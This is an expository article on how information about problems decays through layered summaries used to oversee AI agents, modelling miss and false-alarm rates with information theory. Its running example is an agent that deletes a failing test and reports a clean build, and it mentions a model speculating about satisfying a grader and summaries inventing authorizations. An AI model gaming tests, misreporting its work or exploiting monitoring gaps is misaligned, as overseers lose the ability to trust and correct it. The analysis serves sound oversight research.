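# How fidelity decays across layers of summaries: formal models for oversight

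## Layered summaries and what an overseer needs from them

Layered summarization, also known as recursive or hierarchical summarization, condenses a body of text that is too large for anyone to read. A person or a language model summarizes the text piece by piece, then summarizes groups of those summaries, and repeats the step until one short text remains. Companies that build AI systems use this method for oversight, which means checking what the systems have done and stepping in when something has gone wrong. The overseer is the person or system that decides whether to act after reading only the top summary, and so can't see what earlier summaries left out or got wrong. The mathematical models of this loss come from probability and from information theory, which measures how much of a message survives transmission.

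### Why summaries get stacked

Overseers have more material than they have time to read. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) report in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* that the people OpenAI hired to judge summaries of novels took over 12 hours on average to read one book and another hour to write a summary. Summarizing one short section, or one batch of existing summaries, took less than a fiftieth of that time. AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks in many steps) make the problem worse because they produce records faster than anyone can read them.

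Showing people the whole record does not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies on how people check an agent's work. Participants missed small errors that had large effects when they used a long display that listed the agent's steps with summaries between them.

### From novels to monitoring

OpenAI's book project is the origin of stacked summaries as a tool for overseeing AI. Its procedure, for a typical book, ran as follows:

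1. A program cut the book into about 200 passages of some 600 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one).
2. A version of the language model GPT-3 summarized each passage in at most 128 tokens.
3. The program joined 10 to 13 neighboring summaries into one text, and the same model summarized that text in at most 192 tokens. About 20 summaries remained.
4. The program joined up to eight of these at a time, the model summarized again, and the two steps repeated until a single summary covered the book.

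A *level* is one pass of summarizing, applied either to the source or to the summaries from the level below. Each pass was meant to cut its input to between a tenth and a fifth of its length. Most books needed four levels.

Layered summaries were meant to let people supervise work they had no time to check directly. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) describes the chapter summaries as help for the human evaluator, who could judge a book summary against them without reading the book. But labelers compared each summary only with its direct input, so a summary that faithfully repeated an error from the level below would pass as accurate. Whole-book summaries were rated well below any of the separate steps, and Wu and colleagues attributed this to errors accumulating from level to level.

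*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes a two-level system that Anthropic uses to look for misuse of its Claude models when they operate a computer on a customer's behalf. At the first level, a model reduces one interaction, up to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, to a few hundred tokens. At the second, it merges hundreds of those summaries, usually all from one user, into a report that grades the potential harm and cites representative interactions. A human reviewer reads the report first. If it points to a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others. If it does not, the procedure gives the reviewer no reason to look further, so any harm the report omitted goes undetected.

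Stacking summaries can also help a monitor, since some harms show only across many interactions. A request to click a button may be part of software testing or advertising fraud, and a monitor can seldom tell which from a single request. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested Anthropic's method on malicious computer-use tasks. Two Claude models acting as monitors caught more of the tasks with hierarchical summaries than with written step-by-step reasoning, and the newer model improved more.

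By 2026 the volume of transcripts had grown. In the May 2026 system card (a published safety assessment) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic describes sampling several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training. Tools built on recursive summarization condensed them, a model rated every summary for surprising or concerning behavior, and several researchers read summaries and related transcripts. The most notable finding was that in roughly 0.1% of training episodes the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's stated intent. If that count rests on the summaries, it misses any speculation they left out, and the true share could be higher.

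### Ten problems in 10,000 logs

A fixed case with about the same density makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 work logs, and ten of the logs each contain one *problem*, a fact the overseer would act on if they saw it. A summarizer merges the logs ten at a time into 1,000 summaries, then merges those into 100, then 10, then one. The *fan-in*, b, is the number of items that go into each summary, here 10. The *depth*, L, is the number of levels between the source and the overseer, here 4. OpenAI's labelers needed about 2.5 minutes to read one passage. At that pace, one reader would need about 417 hours to read the 10,000 logs and a few minutes to read the top summary.

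Three rates describe what a level does to a problem:

- The *miss rate*, m, is the chance that a problem in a level's input is no longer recognizable in its output.
- The *survival rate*, s = 1 − m, is the chance that it still is.
- The *false-alarm rate*, f, is the chance that a level's output reports a problem where its input showed none.

If the ten problems are distributed at random among the logs, there is about a 96% chance that no two of them share a first-level summary. Nearly every problem is therefore first summarized alongside nine harmless logs. At the fourth level, a single summary covers all the problems that haven't been dropped. The pyramid contains 1,111 summaries, but at most 31 of them (ten at each of the first three levels, and the top one) ever have a problem in their input and can therefore lose one.

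### Omission, distortion and invention

A summary can fail its source in three ways, which one sentence from a log is enough to show.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Source | The payment test kept failing, so the agent deleted it and reported a clean build. |
| Omission | The agent worked on the payment code and reported a clean build. |
| Distortion | The agent tidied up the payment tests and reported a clean build. |
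| Invention | The payment test kept failing, so the agent deleted it, reported a clean build and switched off the backups. |

Omission and distortion both count toward the miss rate, because in either case the overseer sees nothing to act on. After the omission, no reader of the summary could guess that a test was gone, whereas the distorted sentence still mentions the tests, so a suspicious reader might ask what "tidied up" means. Invention raises the false-alarm rate when it adds a problem, but it can also hide one. If the summarizer had made up a manager's approval for the deletion, the real problem would have looked harmless at the next level, so that kind of invention belongs with distortion.

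In OpenAI's project, a model distorted a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks the main character for "their hand", meaning for a dance, as the rest of the chapter makes clear. The model, which had only the passage and some earlier summaries, wrote that the request was for "her hand in marriage". Nothing in that sentence would have alerted a summarizer at the next level to the error.

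Recent measurements show how often agents' summaries invent information. Agents on long tasks run out of context, the amount of text a model can take in at once, so they write summaries and later resume from them. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) compared such summaries with the record of what the agents were allowed to do. It found that 1.2% to 2.4% of the summaries stated a restriction that the record did not support, and 0.1% to 1.3% stated an unsupported authorization. Two AI readers confirmed these cases, but they read only the summaries that a rule-based filter had flagged, so the real rates may be higher. Invented authorizations are worse for an overseer because they make a forbidden act look approved.

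### Fidelity for a purpose

How much of a text survives is one question, and whether the problem survives is another. Take a log that records ten facts, one of them the deleted test, and this summary of it:

> The agent upgraded three libraries, fixed a date bug, rewrote the payment error messages, renamed two modules, updated the documentation, answered a reviewer's question, cut the build time by a minute, opened a ticket for the login page and reported a clean build.

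The summary correctly reports nine of the log's ten facts, so it scores 90% as an account of the log. But it is useless or slightly harmful to the overseer, because it offers reassurance while omitting the deleted test. The summary "The agent deleted a failing payment test" would be better to send to the overseer, even though it keeps only one of the ten facts.

Published quality scores mostly measure overall fidelity. Anthropic's staff compared first-level summaries with the original interactions and rated 96% of them accurate enough for judging harm and 98% complete enough. These scores are good, and the sample included staged attacks as well as ordinary use. But the scores are averages over all summaries, while the miss rate covers only summaries whose input contains a problem. In the example, 98% completeness at the first level leaves 20 deficient summaries out of 1,000. The miss rate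 could be anywhere from zero, if none of the ten problems fall in those 20, to one, if all of them do.

A summarizer should do better on the second measure if it is told what the overseer is looking for, and Anthropic's design relies on this. Its prompt specifies potential harms and instructs the summarizer to also flag plainly harmful use that the specification does not cover. Sumers and colleagues report that the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the specification did not explicitly cover. This example shows that the open-ended instruction can work, but not how often it does.

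### Channels, chains and bits

Four ideas from information theory and probability make the distinction exact.

A *channel* is a table that gives the probability of each output for each input. For one log passing through one level, with a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the table is:

| Input | Output reports a problem | Output reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| No problem | 0.01 | 0.99 |

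A *Markov chain* is a sequence of stages in which each stage depends only on the one just before it. If a first-level summary describes a log as routine, the second level has the same 1% chance of reporting a problem whether or not the log records a deleted test. In OpenAI's procedure, the model also saw earlier summaries from the same level, so a single branch of the pyramid, followed on its own, is not a Markov chain. The levels do form a Markov chain if all the summaries at each level are treated together as one stage. A reviewer who opens the original interactions, as Anthropic's do, is outside the chain because what they see no longer depends only on the summaries.

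*Entropy*, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. For a quantity that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If ten of 10,000 logs contain a problem, whether a randomly chosen log is one of them has an entropy of only 0.0114 bits, because the answer is nearly always no. The overseer needs only about 111 bits, or 14 bytes, of information if it identifies all ten problem logs.

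*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. If half of all logs contained a problem, the channel in the table would deliver 0.72 bits out of a possible 1. If only ten in 10,000 did, it would deliver about 0.0055 bits out of a possible 0.0114, which is less than half. The survival rate is 90% in both cases, but false alarms matter more when problems are rare. Applied to each of the 10,000 logs, the channel yields on average nine true reports and about 100 false ones.

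Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Hierarchical Memory for Language Agents*, use these quantities to define both kinds of fidelity. Let G be a group of texts, R its summary, and Q the answer to the question a reader brings. Overall fidelity is the share of the group's information that the summary preserves, I(G;R)/H(G). Fidelity for a purpose is the share of the relevant information that it preserves, I(Q;R)/I(Q;G). An inequality connects them:

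fidelity for the purpose ≥ 1 − (1 − overall fidelity) / r

Here r = I(Q;G)/H(G) is the fraction of the group's information that bears on the question. When r is large, a summary that preserves most of the information also preserves most of what the question needs. In oversight, r is small. Suppose a batch of logs holds 2,000 bits and settles the overseer's yes-or-no question, whose two answers were equally likely beforehand, so that r = 1/2,000. A summary that preserves 99% of the information loses 20 bits, and the one bit that answers the question could be among them. The inequality then gives a lower bound of 1 − 0.01/0.0005 = −19, which guarantees nothing, because the share preserved cannot fall below zero anyway. The bound becomes positive only when the summary preserves more than 99.95% of the information, and a summary a tenth as long as its source will hardly come close to that.

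High general quality, then, is not enough to make a chain of summaries reliable unless it is close to perfect. The rates that matter are m and f at each level, for the kind of problem the overseer cares about. Because losses compound from one level to the next, each level has to do better than the result the overseer wants from the whole chain. For the 10,000 logs, the design problem is to find the values of m and f at each of the four levels that keep a chosen number of the ten problems (say, nine or five) recognizable in the top summary, with few enough false reports that the overseer can still act.

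## Independent errors and the per-level rates an overseer can tolerate

The simplest model of a chain of summaries assumes that each level makes its errors independently of the others. Two rates per level, m and f, then determine how many of the ten problems and how many false reports reach the overseer.

### A level as a two-by-two table

The general table for one log passing through one level is:

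| Input | Output reports a problem | Output reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | 1 − m | m |
| No problem | f | 1 − f |

Information theorists call this a binary asymmetric channel. *Parameters of Codes for the Binary Asymmetric Channel* (2020) notes two well-known special cases: the Z-channel, in which one error rate is zero, and the symmetric channel, in which the two rates are equal.

A Z-channel with f = 0 is the closest match to ordinary summarizing, because a summary can omit a problem but never adds one to a clean log. After an omission, the overseer can't tell the log from a clean one.

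The symmetric channel is the simplest to analyze, but it is a poor model of summaries. With m and f both at 5%, the first level alone would produce false reports of problems in about 500 of the 10,000 logs.

In the erasure channel, which Silverman and Chang (1960) define in *Topics in the Theory of Discrete Information Channels*, each symbol arrives either correctly or as an "x", so the receiver knows when something is missing. The equivalent in a summary would be a line such as "Log 4,417 was too long to process." If half of all logs contained a problem and the error rate were 10%, one level of summary would deliver 0.90 bits per log as an erasure channel, 0.76 as a Z-channel and 0.53 as a symmetric channel.

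Visible losses take time to check, because erasures affect clean logs as often as logs with problems. If each of four levels erased 10% of the logs that reached it, about 3,440 of the 10,000 logs would be marked as unread. Reopening them at the pace of OpenAI's labelers would take about 143 hours and turn up three or four problems. Ordinary summaries don't mark what they leave out, so the table with m and f describes them better.

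### Multiplying the tables

Feeding one level's output into the next corresponds to multiplying their tables as matrices. Silverman (1955) analyzed the two-by-two case in *On binary channels and their cascades*. With two levels, a log that contains a problem can end up with a report in two ways. Both levels pass the problem on, or the first level loses it and the second happens to invent one. The chance of a report is therefore

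S = (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) + m₁f₂

A clean log ends up with a report if the first level invents a problem and the second passes it on, or if the first level is correct and the second invents one:

F = f₁(1 − m₂) + (1 − f₁)f₂

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

S − F = (1 − m₁ − f₁)(1 − m₂ − f₂)

For a single level, 1 − m − f is the chance of a report when there is a problem minus the chance when there is none. At 1, a report settles whether there is a problem, and at 0, reports are equally likely either way, so the level is useless. Multiplying the values for each level gives the exact value for the whole chain, for any number of levels, even if their rates differ. The absolute value is the Dobrushin coefficient of the channel, a standard measure of how much a channel blurs the difference between its inputs. For a symmetric channel with error rate δ, *Dissipation of information in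 channels with input constraints* (2014) gives the coefficient as |1 − 2δ|, which is the same formula with m = f = δ.

For L identical levels, write d for 1 − m − f. The chances of a report at the top are then

F = f(1 − dᴸ)/(m + f) for a clean log, and S = F + dᴸ for a log with a problem.

Silverman and Chang derive an equivalent formula and conclude that an infinitely long cascade destroys all the information fed into it. This happens because d is below 1, so its powers shrink toward zero. With m = 5% and f = 0.1%, S and F both approach 0.1/5.1, so every log would have about a 2% chance of a report at the top, whether or not it contained a problem. A pyramid over 10,000 logs has only four levels, which keeps it well short of that limit.

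If levels never invent problems, then f = 0 and the formula reduces to

S = sᴸ

A problem reaches the overseer only if every level passes it on. If errors are independent, the probability of this is the product of the pass rates at each level. With four levels and a 5% miss rate at each, about 81% of problems (0.95⁴) reach the overseer.

### Control loss in firms

Economists had used the same power law since the 1960s to ask why firms do not grow without limit. *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) starts from the fact that one manager can supervise only so many people. A larger firm therefore needs more ranks, and each rank has to pass information up and instructions down. As evidence that passing messages along distorts them, Williamson cited Frederic Bartlett's experiments on serial reproduction, in which each person retells or redraws what the previous person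 produced. In one example from Williamson, quoted in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015), eighteen people in turn redrew a picture of an owl, and the last drawing was a recognizable cat.

Williamson defined control as the fraction *a* of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If *a* is the same at every rank, the lowest rank in a firm with n ranks carries out a fraction aⁿ⁻¹ of the top rank's intentions. Five ranks have four handovers, which correspond to four levels of summarizing.

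The firm's size is limited because its wage bill grows faster than its useful output as it adds ranks. If each manager has ten subordinates and *a* is 0.9, for example, adding a rank multiplies the wage bill by ten but useful output by only nine. If the firm keeps adding ranks, wages eventually overtake revenue, so some number of ranks is the most profitable.

The multiplication carries over to summaries, but much of the rest of Williamson's model does not. His *a* measures overall fidelity as a share of everything a superior intends, whereas s is the chance that one kind of fact gets through. His *a* also combines losses on the way up with losses on the way down, and an overseer can remove most of the downward loss by giving the same written instructions to every summarizer directly. The model also has no counterpart to a false alarm.

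Later economists disputed the conclusion about firm size. *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms* (Goubko and Mishin, 2008) reviews models in which *a* depends on people's effort. In Calvo and Wellisz's model (1978), a firm's ability to grow depends on how managers monitor their staff, and in Qian's (1994), control loss does not limit growth. Goubko and Mishin's own model gives every manager between a worker and the top a separate effort level, multiplies these levels together, and lets the firm pay to raise any of them. The firm may then grow without limit if the cost of a manager rises less than proportionally with the size of the group managed.

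That describes a pyramid of summaries better than a fixed *a* does. An operator can lower the miss rate with a stronger model, a better prompt or a longer summary, and has to decide which levels to spend money on.

### Tolerable miss rates

To find what the overseer can tolerate, run the law backwards. If the chain must deliver a fraction D of the problems and f is zero, each of L equal levels can have a miss rate of at most

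m = 1 − D^(1/L)

The last column of the table supposes that the overseer also overlooks 5% of the problems that do appear in the top summary.

| Problems to detect | Two levels | Four levels | Eight levels | Four levels, overseer notices 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29.3% | 15.9% | 8.3% | 14.8% |
| 80% | 10.6% | 5.4% | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| 90% | 5.1% | 2.6% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 95% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.64% | 0% |
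| 99% | 0.50% | 0.25% | 0.13% | impossible |

An overseer can detect half the problems through four levels even if each level hides nearly one in six. Detecting 90% requires that each level hide no more than about one in 38, and detecting 99% requires no more than about one in 400.

Merging the logs 100 at a time would take two levels instead of four, which would roughly double the tolerable error rate per level, but a summarizer covering 100 items may well miss more of them.

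The overseer's *hit rate*, h, is the chance of noticing a problem that is in the top summary. It acts as one more level, so detection is h × S and cannot exceed h. Even with perfect summaries, an overseer with a 95% hit rate detects only 95% of problems. That rate may be generous, because participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies overlooked small but consequential errors in displays of an agent's steps.

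Real levels are unlikely to have equal survival rates. For four levels with different rates, the overall survival rate is the product S = s₁s₂s₃s₄, and the worst level sets a ceiling. If one level loses 20% of the problems, the chain cannot deliver more than 80%. Uneven rates do little harm if the average stays the same. Miss rates of 2%, 4%, 6% and 8% deliver 81.4% of the problems, against 81.5% for four levels at 5%. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* (1984), which simulated Williamson's model for hierarchies of 3 to 11 levels, concluded that control has to be uniformly high throughout an organization whose parts depend on one another. The arithmetic above implies that, for a chain of summaries, high survival rates matter more than uniform ones.

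Since the order of the factors makes no difference when f is zero, cutting the miss rate by a percentage point improves detection by about the same amount at any level. But it costs more at the first level, where 1,000 of the 1,111 summaries are written, all from full logs. Suppose every level starts with a 5% miss rate and a stronger model would cut that to 1%. Using the stronger model only at the upper three levels raises detection from 81% to 92%. Using it only at the first level raises detection to 85% and requires nine times as many summaries from that model. After the upper three levels are upgraded, most of the remaining loss comes from the first level's 5% miss rate, which only better first-level summaries can reduce.

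For planning, a simpler rule is often enough. The total loss is at most the sum of the losses at each level:

1 − S ≤ m₁ + m₂ + … + mᴸ

Each lost problem is lost at one level, and a level loses at most its miss rate times the number of problems that reach it. The total share lost is therefore at most the sum of the miss rates. An operator willing to lose 10% of the problems can allow miss rates of 2.5% at each of four levels, or 7% at the first and 1% at each of the other three. This bound holds even if errors are not independent, as long as each miss rate applies to the problems that actually reach that level.

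Researchers who study firms have disputed the additive rule. Marris and Mueller argued in 1980 that errors grow linearly with the length of the chain of command. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn call this illogical, because a rank can only garble what reached it intact. In their example, one handover passes on 90% of the instructions and the next passes on 95%, so 85.5% arrive. They are right about the exact law, but adding the losses gives 85%, which errs on the safe side by half a percentage point. The gap becomes serious only when losses are large. Four levels that each lose 30% of the problems reaching them lose 76% in total, while addition gives 120%.

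### False alarms when problems are rare

Take the 10,000 logs again, with m = 5% and f = 0.1% at every level, and follow each log separately to the top.

| After level | Problems still reported | False alarms | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| 2 | 9.0 | 19 | 32% |
| 3 | 8.6 | 28 | 23% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 37 | 18% |

About eight of the ten problems reach the overseer, along with 37 false alarms. Most of the reports are false alarms, even though the false-alarm rate is 50 times lower than the miss rate, because 9,990 logs can generate a false alarm and only ten can generate a true one.

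This is the effect of the *base rate*, the share of logs that contain a problem in the first place. If the base rate is p, the share of reports that are real is

pS / (pS + (1 − p)F)

If one log in ten contained a problem, the same four levels would produce about 815 true reports and 33 false ones, so 96% would be true. A summarizer tested on logs full of staged problems can therefore look far more trustworthy than it will be in use.

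For half of the reports to describe real problems at the true base rate of one in 1,000, f would have to fall to about 0.022% per level, or one invented problem per 4,500 logs. That is less than 1/200 of the miss rate.

The quantity 1 − m − f can't substitute for the two rates here. Swapping them, so that m = 0.1% and f = 5%, leaves 1 − m − f at 0.949 at every level, but the chain now delivers nearly all ten problems, along with about 1,850 false alarms.

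How much false alarms matter depends on whether the overseer can check them. If the overseer can open the logs behind the 45 reports, checking them all at 2.5 minutes each takes less than two hours, compared with 417 hours to read everything. In that case, the operator should accept a higher f in exchange for a lower m, for example by telling summarizers to report anything doubtful. But an overseer who has to act on the top summary alone would be wrong on about four in five reports.

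Following each log separately is an idealization, because it treats the top summary as a list of 10,000 answers, one per log, and gives every level a fresh chance to invent a problem for each log. A real fourth-level summarizer reads ten short texts and knows nothing about most of the logs underneath. If f applies instead to each item that a summarizer reads, nearly all the false alarms arise at the first level, because the upper levels read only 1,110 items in total. About ten false alarms then reach the overseer instead of 37, and nearly half of the reports are real. Anyone reporting a measured false-alarm rate therefore needs to specify whether it is per log at each level or per item read.

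The idealization also assumes that the top summary has room for every report. At OpenAI's limit of 192 tokens, 45 reports would get about four tokens each.

### A share of the problems or at least one

The 81% detection rate is an average. If ten problems survive or disappear independently, a 5% miss rate at each of four levels gives a 13% chance that all ten reach the top, a 72% chance that at least eight do, and about a 1 in 20 million chance that none do.

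An overseer who only needs to know that something is wrong can therefore manage with poor summaries. For k problems, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − (1 − S)ᵏ. With ten problems and four levels, different goals tolerate very different miss rates:

| Goal | Highest miss rate per level |
|---|---|
| 95% chance that at least one problem arrives | 28.7% |
| Nine of the ten arrive on average | 2.6% |
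| 90% chance that all ten arrive | 0.26% |

Which row applies depends on whether the problems are related. If all ten logs show the same bad habit, such as deleting failing tests, one report may be enough to start an investigation that finds the rest. If the ten problems are unrelated, any that are left out of the summaries stay unfixed.

The first row is also the least secure, because it relies on ten separate chances, and if summarizers regularly overlook that kind of problem, they may miss all ten. Nor does it help with a single serious incident. When k is 1, the chance that the incident reaches the overseer is S, so at a 5% miss rate the overseer never hears of nearly one such incident in five.

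### Error rates from clinical notes

Medicine has some of the most careful counts of what summaries omit and invent. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' consultations. They tried 18 set-ups, most of which varied the prompt or the sequence of steps, with 25 transcripts each. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and every transcript sentence against the note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

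Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) stated something that the transcript did not support. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 1,712 (3.45%) were clinically relevant but missing from the note. The reviewers classified 84 of the unsupported sentences and 286 of the omissions as major, meaning that they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

Neither of these rates measures the quantity the model defines, so they can't be put straight into it. If they could, four levels with m = 3.45% and f = 1.47% would deliver 8.7 of the ten problems, with about 545 false alarms.

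The omission rate has the wrong denominator. It divides by every sentence in the transcript, including greetings and small talk that no note should contain. A miss rate divides by the relevant sentences only, and the result depends heavily on how many of those there were:

| Share of transcript sentences that were relevant | Miss rate | Problems that survive four levels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.5% | 87% |
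| Half | 6.9% | 75% |
| 30% | 12% | 61% |
| A tenth | 35% | 18% |

The 30% row is a rough estimate. If each of the 12,999 note sentences stood for one relevant transcript sentence, adding the 1,712 omitted ones would give about 14,700 relevant sentences, or 30% of all transcript sentences. Note sentences often combine several remarks, so the true share may be higher and the miss rate lower. The miss rate is also an average over all relevant sentences. The closest match to a problem is a sentence whose omission would count as major. The study counted 286 such omissions but doesn't report how many sentences of this kind the transcripts contained.

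The 1.47% rate of unsupported sentences can't be used directly as f, because it is per sentence of output and f is per log. A note had about 29 sentences, so the chance of an error somewhere in it is much higher. The 84 major errors come to almost one for every five notes. If each fell in a different note and looked like a new problem, f would be about 19%, and a single level would raise false alarms for nearly 1,900 of the 10,000 logs. That is an upper limit, because many of these errors would not look like problems to an overseer. Of the 191 unsupported sentences, 56 denied something relevant that the transcript contained. Such an error can hide a real problem, so it may belong in the miss rate.

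Error rates also varied widely around the averages. In one set-up, major omissions fell from 61 to none after the researchers rewrote the prompt. In another, they had the language model extract a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note. Compared with a structured prompt without this step, major omissions rose from 24 to 47 and major unsupported statements from 4 to 25. The extra pass over the text counts as a level in the formal model, and the direction of the change is consistent with the multiplicative law. But the prompts also differed, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the extra pass.

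GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may do better. On the other hand, all the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product had used the study's baseline prompts. Their rate of unsupported statements is also at the bottom of the published range, which *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summarization, gives as 1.47% to 61.6%. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* (2025) found rates of 23% to 25% in summaries of reports on stroke procedures. One of those summaries described a successful operation as unsuccessful. These figures can't simply be averaged, since studies differ in their tasks, models and definitions of error.

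Clinicians who wrote notes from the same kind of transcript made slightly more unsupported statements than the model but left out less. That pattern of errors is better for an overseer who can check reports against the source.

### Assumptions behind the law

Applying the multiplicative law to survival rates measured separately at each level assumes that errors at different levels are independent. Summarizers that share a blind spot violate this assumption, and the true survival rate can then be higher or lower than the product.

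The simple law, sᴸ, also assumes constant rates, with the same m for obvious and subtle problems, for short and long inputs, and for this month's logs and next month's. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn dropped the assumption that rates stay constant over time in a simulation of one manager and one subordinate. The manager uses each report to decide what to ask next, so a poor report leads to a poor question and then to a worse report. In eight of ten runs, each with 100 rounds of decisions, control collapsed suddenly and did not recover. They saw these collapses only after making answers deteriorate faster than questions, by raising question quality to the power 1.2. When answer quality fell in proportion to question quality, control varied but never collapsed.

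The simulation shows a loop that an overseer could create by accident, though it does not show that collapse is inevitable. If the overseer revises the summarizers' instructions based on past summaries, a kind of problem that the summaries omit may also drop out of the instructions. The summarizers would then miss that kind of problem more often with each round.

Another assumption is that each level receives a problem once and passes it on once, but signal relays don't have to work this way. In his summary of the 1955 work in *Processing and Transmission of Information* by Caldwell, Elias and colleagues, Silverman points out that relay stations can keep the capacity of a long cascade close to that of a single channel if they have time to decode and re-encode the message. One simple method is to send every digit several times. If one of the channel's two symbols never appears by mistake,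 a single surviving copy of it is enough to show that it was sent.

A summarizer could likewise mention each problem in two places. If the two mentions survived independently, a 5% miss rate would fall to 0.25%, low enough for four levels to deliver 99% of the problems. But the agent that wrote the log may have recorded each problem only once, which would leave the miss rate at 5% for the first level. With 0.25% at the other three levels, 94% of the problems would arrive. In practice, a summarizer that considers a fact unimportant will probably drop both mentions, and every repetition takes up space that could go to another problem.

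Finally, the law assumes that nobody goes back to the source. Marris and Mueller's model of the firm allowed effective monitoring to reduce errors as messages passed along the chain. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because no monitoring can make a copy more faithful than the original. For summaries, it is more useful to compare a later copy with an earlier one. If the first-level summary leaves out a deleted test, a monitor can add it to a later summary only by reading the log. The chance that the problem reaches the overseer is then no longer a product of survival rates.

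## The data processing inequality: what it proves and what it leaves open

The *data processing inequality*, a basic theorem of information theory, guarantees that the top summary contains no more information about the problems than the logs do. It holds for any chain in which each level works only from the output of the level below, even if errors at different levels are not independent.

### Statement and proof

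Let Q be the answer to the overseer's question, such as which of the 10,000 logs contain a problem. Let X be the logs, and let T₁ to T₄ be all the text that each of the four levels produces. If these form a Markov chain, then

I(Q;T₄) ≤ I(Q;T₃) ≤ I(Q;T₂) ≤ I(Q;T₁) ≤ I(Q;X)

The proof uses the chain rule for information: two texts together contain what one of them contains about Q, plus whatever the other adds. Either text can come first, so for the first two levels

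I(Q;T₁,T₂) = I(Q;T₁) + I(Q;T₂|T₁) = I(Q;T₂) + I(Q;T₁|T₂)

The term I(Q;T₂|T₁) is what T₂ adds for someone who already has T₁. The second level worked only from T₁, so this term is zero, and rearranging gives

I(Q;T₁) − I(Q;T₂) = I(Q;T₁|T₂)

The right-hand side can't be negative, because on average an extra text never increases uncertainty, and this proves the inequality. The right-hand side is also the exact loss at each level, which is how much someone who has read that level's output could still learn about Q from its input.

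The two-by-two tables from the previous section illustrate this in bits. If each log has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a problem, the 10,000 logs hold about 114 bits of information about which ones do.

| After level | Bits left with m = 5%, f = 0 | Bits left with m = 5%, f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the logs) | 114 | 114 |
| 1 | 106 | 87 |
| 2 | 100 | 74 |
| 3 | 94 | 65 |
| 4 | 88 | 58 |

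The inequality guarantees only that neither column rises from one level to the next. It would hold if all four levels kept all 114 bits, or if the first level lost them all.

Arguments against recursive summarization sometimes claim more from the inequality than it proves. *ConCise* (2026), a method for answering questions over several rounds of document retrieval, applies the inequality round by round to a summary that a model keeps rewriting. *ConCise* instead adds each round's conclusions to a list and never compresses them again. This protects the conclusions, but the inequalities only show where a rewritten summary could lose information, since each allows equality. The list also grows with every round. An overseer of the 10,000 logs who received every first-level summary unchanged would have 1,000 summaries to read.

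### When a level loses nothing

A level loses no information about Q exactly when I(Q;T₁|T₂) is zero, in which case statisticians call T₂ *sufficient* for Q. Makur and Zheng (2015), in *Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for f-Divergences*, express this condition as a second Markov chain, Q → T₂ → T₁, which means that once someone knows the summary, the text behind it adds no information about Q. For example, a list of the ten log numbers is sufficient for the question of which logs contain a problem but useless for the question of what the agents did wrong.

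A summary can be sufficient for each part of a question and still be insufficient for the whole. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give the example of one agent that knows which of two equally likely connector types a customer ordered and another that knows which type arrived. If each agent reports only the probability that the order and the delivery match, both correctly answer 50%. Together, these reports give no information about whether the two match, a full bit that the connector types would have revealed. In a fuller version of the task, which also included capacity and temperature limits, pooling such probabilities gave the right verdict in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications gave it in all 60.

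Chu and Shen define the *reporting loss* as the penalty that remains when every agent reports its own probability exactly. In a separate task with nine settings, the theoretical loss matched the measured penalty for the model Qwen3.5-27B to within 0.02 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Such close agreement is possible because the tasks were synthetic, with known probabilities. A first-level summarizer that only has to decide whether each log contains a problem can fail in the same way if the problem is a mismatch between two logs.

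A similar measure applies to teams of AI agents that pass short messages, or relays, from one agent to the next. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, define the *relay information loss* as

Δ = I(M;Y|X′) − I(m;Y|X′)

Here M is everything the sender has in its context, m is the relay, Y is what the next agent has to work out, and X′ is the next agent's own instructions and first observation. The data processing inequality guarantees that Δ is never negative. It is zero when the relay is sufficient for the next agent's task. But a relay with zero loss by this measure can still drop a detail that the next agent doesn't need and a later one does. Every level in a pyramid of summaries therefore has to preserve what the overseer needs, even if the summarizer directly above has no use for it.

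### What breaks the chain

The proof assumes only that whatever a level adds to its input is independent of Q. Random choices meet this condition, including the partly random word choices of language models, and so does general knowledge. Information about what a deleted test usually means will lower a model's miss rate, but that information is the same whichever logs contain a problem.

A summarizer that re-reads the source breaks the premise, so I(Q;T₂) can be larger than I(Q;T₁). It still can't exceed I(Q;X), because no part of the logs can contain more information about Q than the full logs do.

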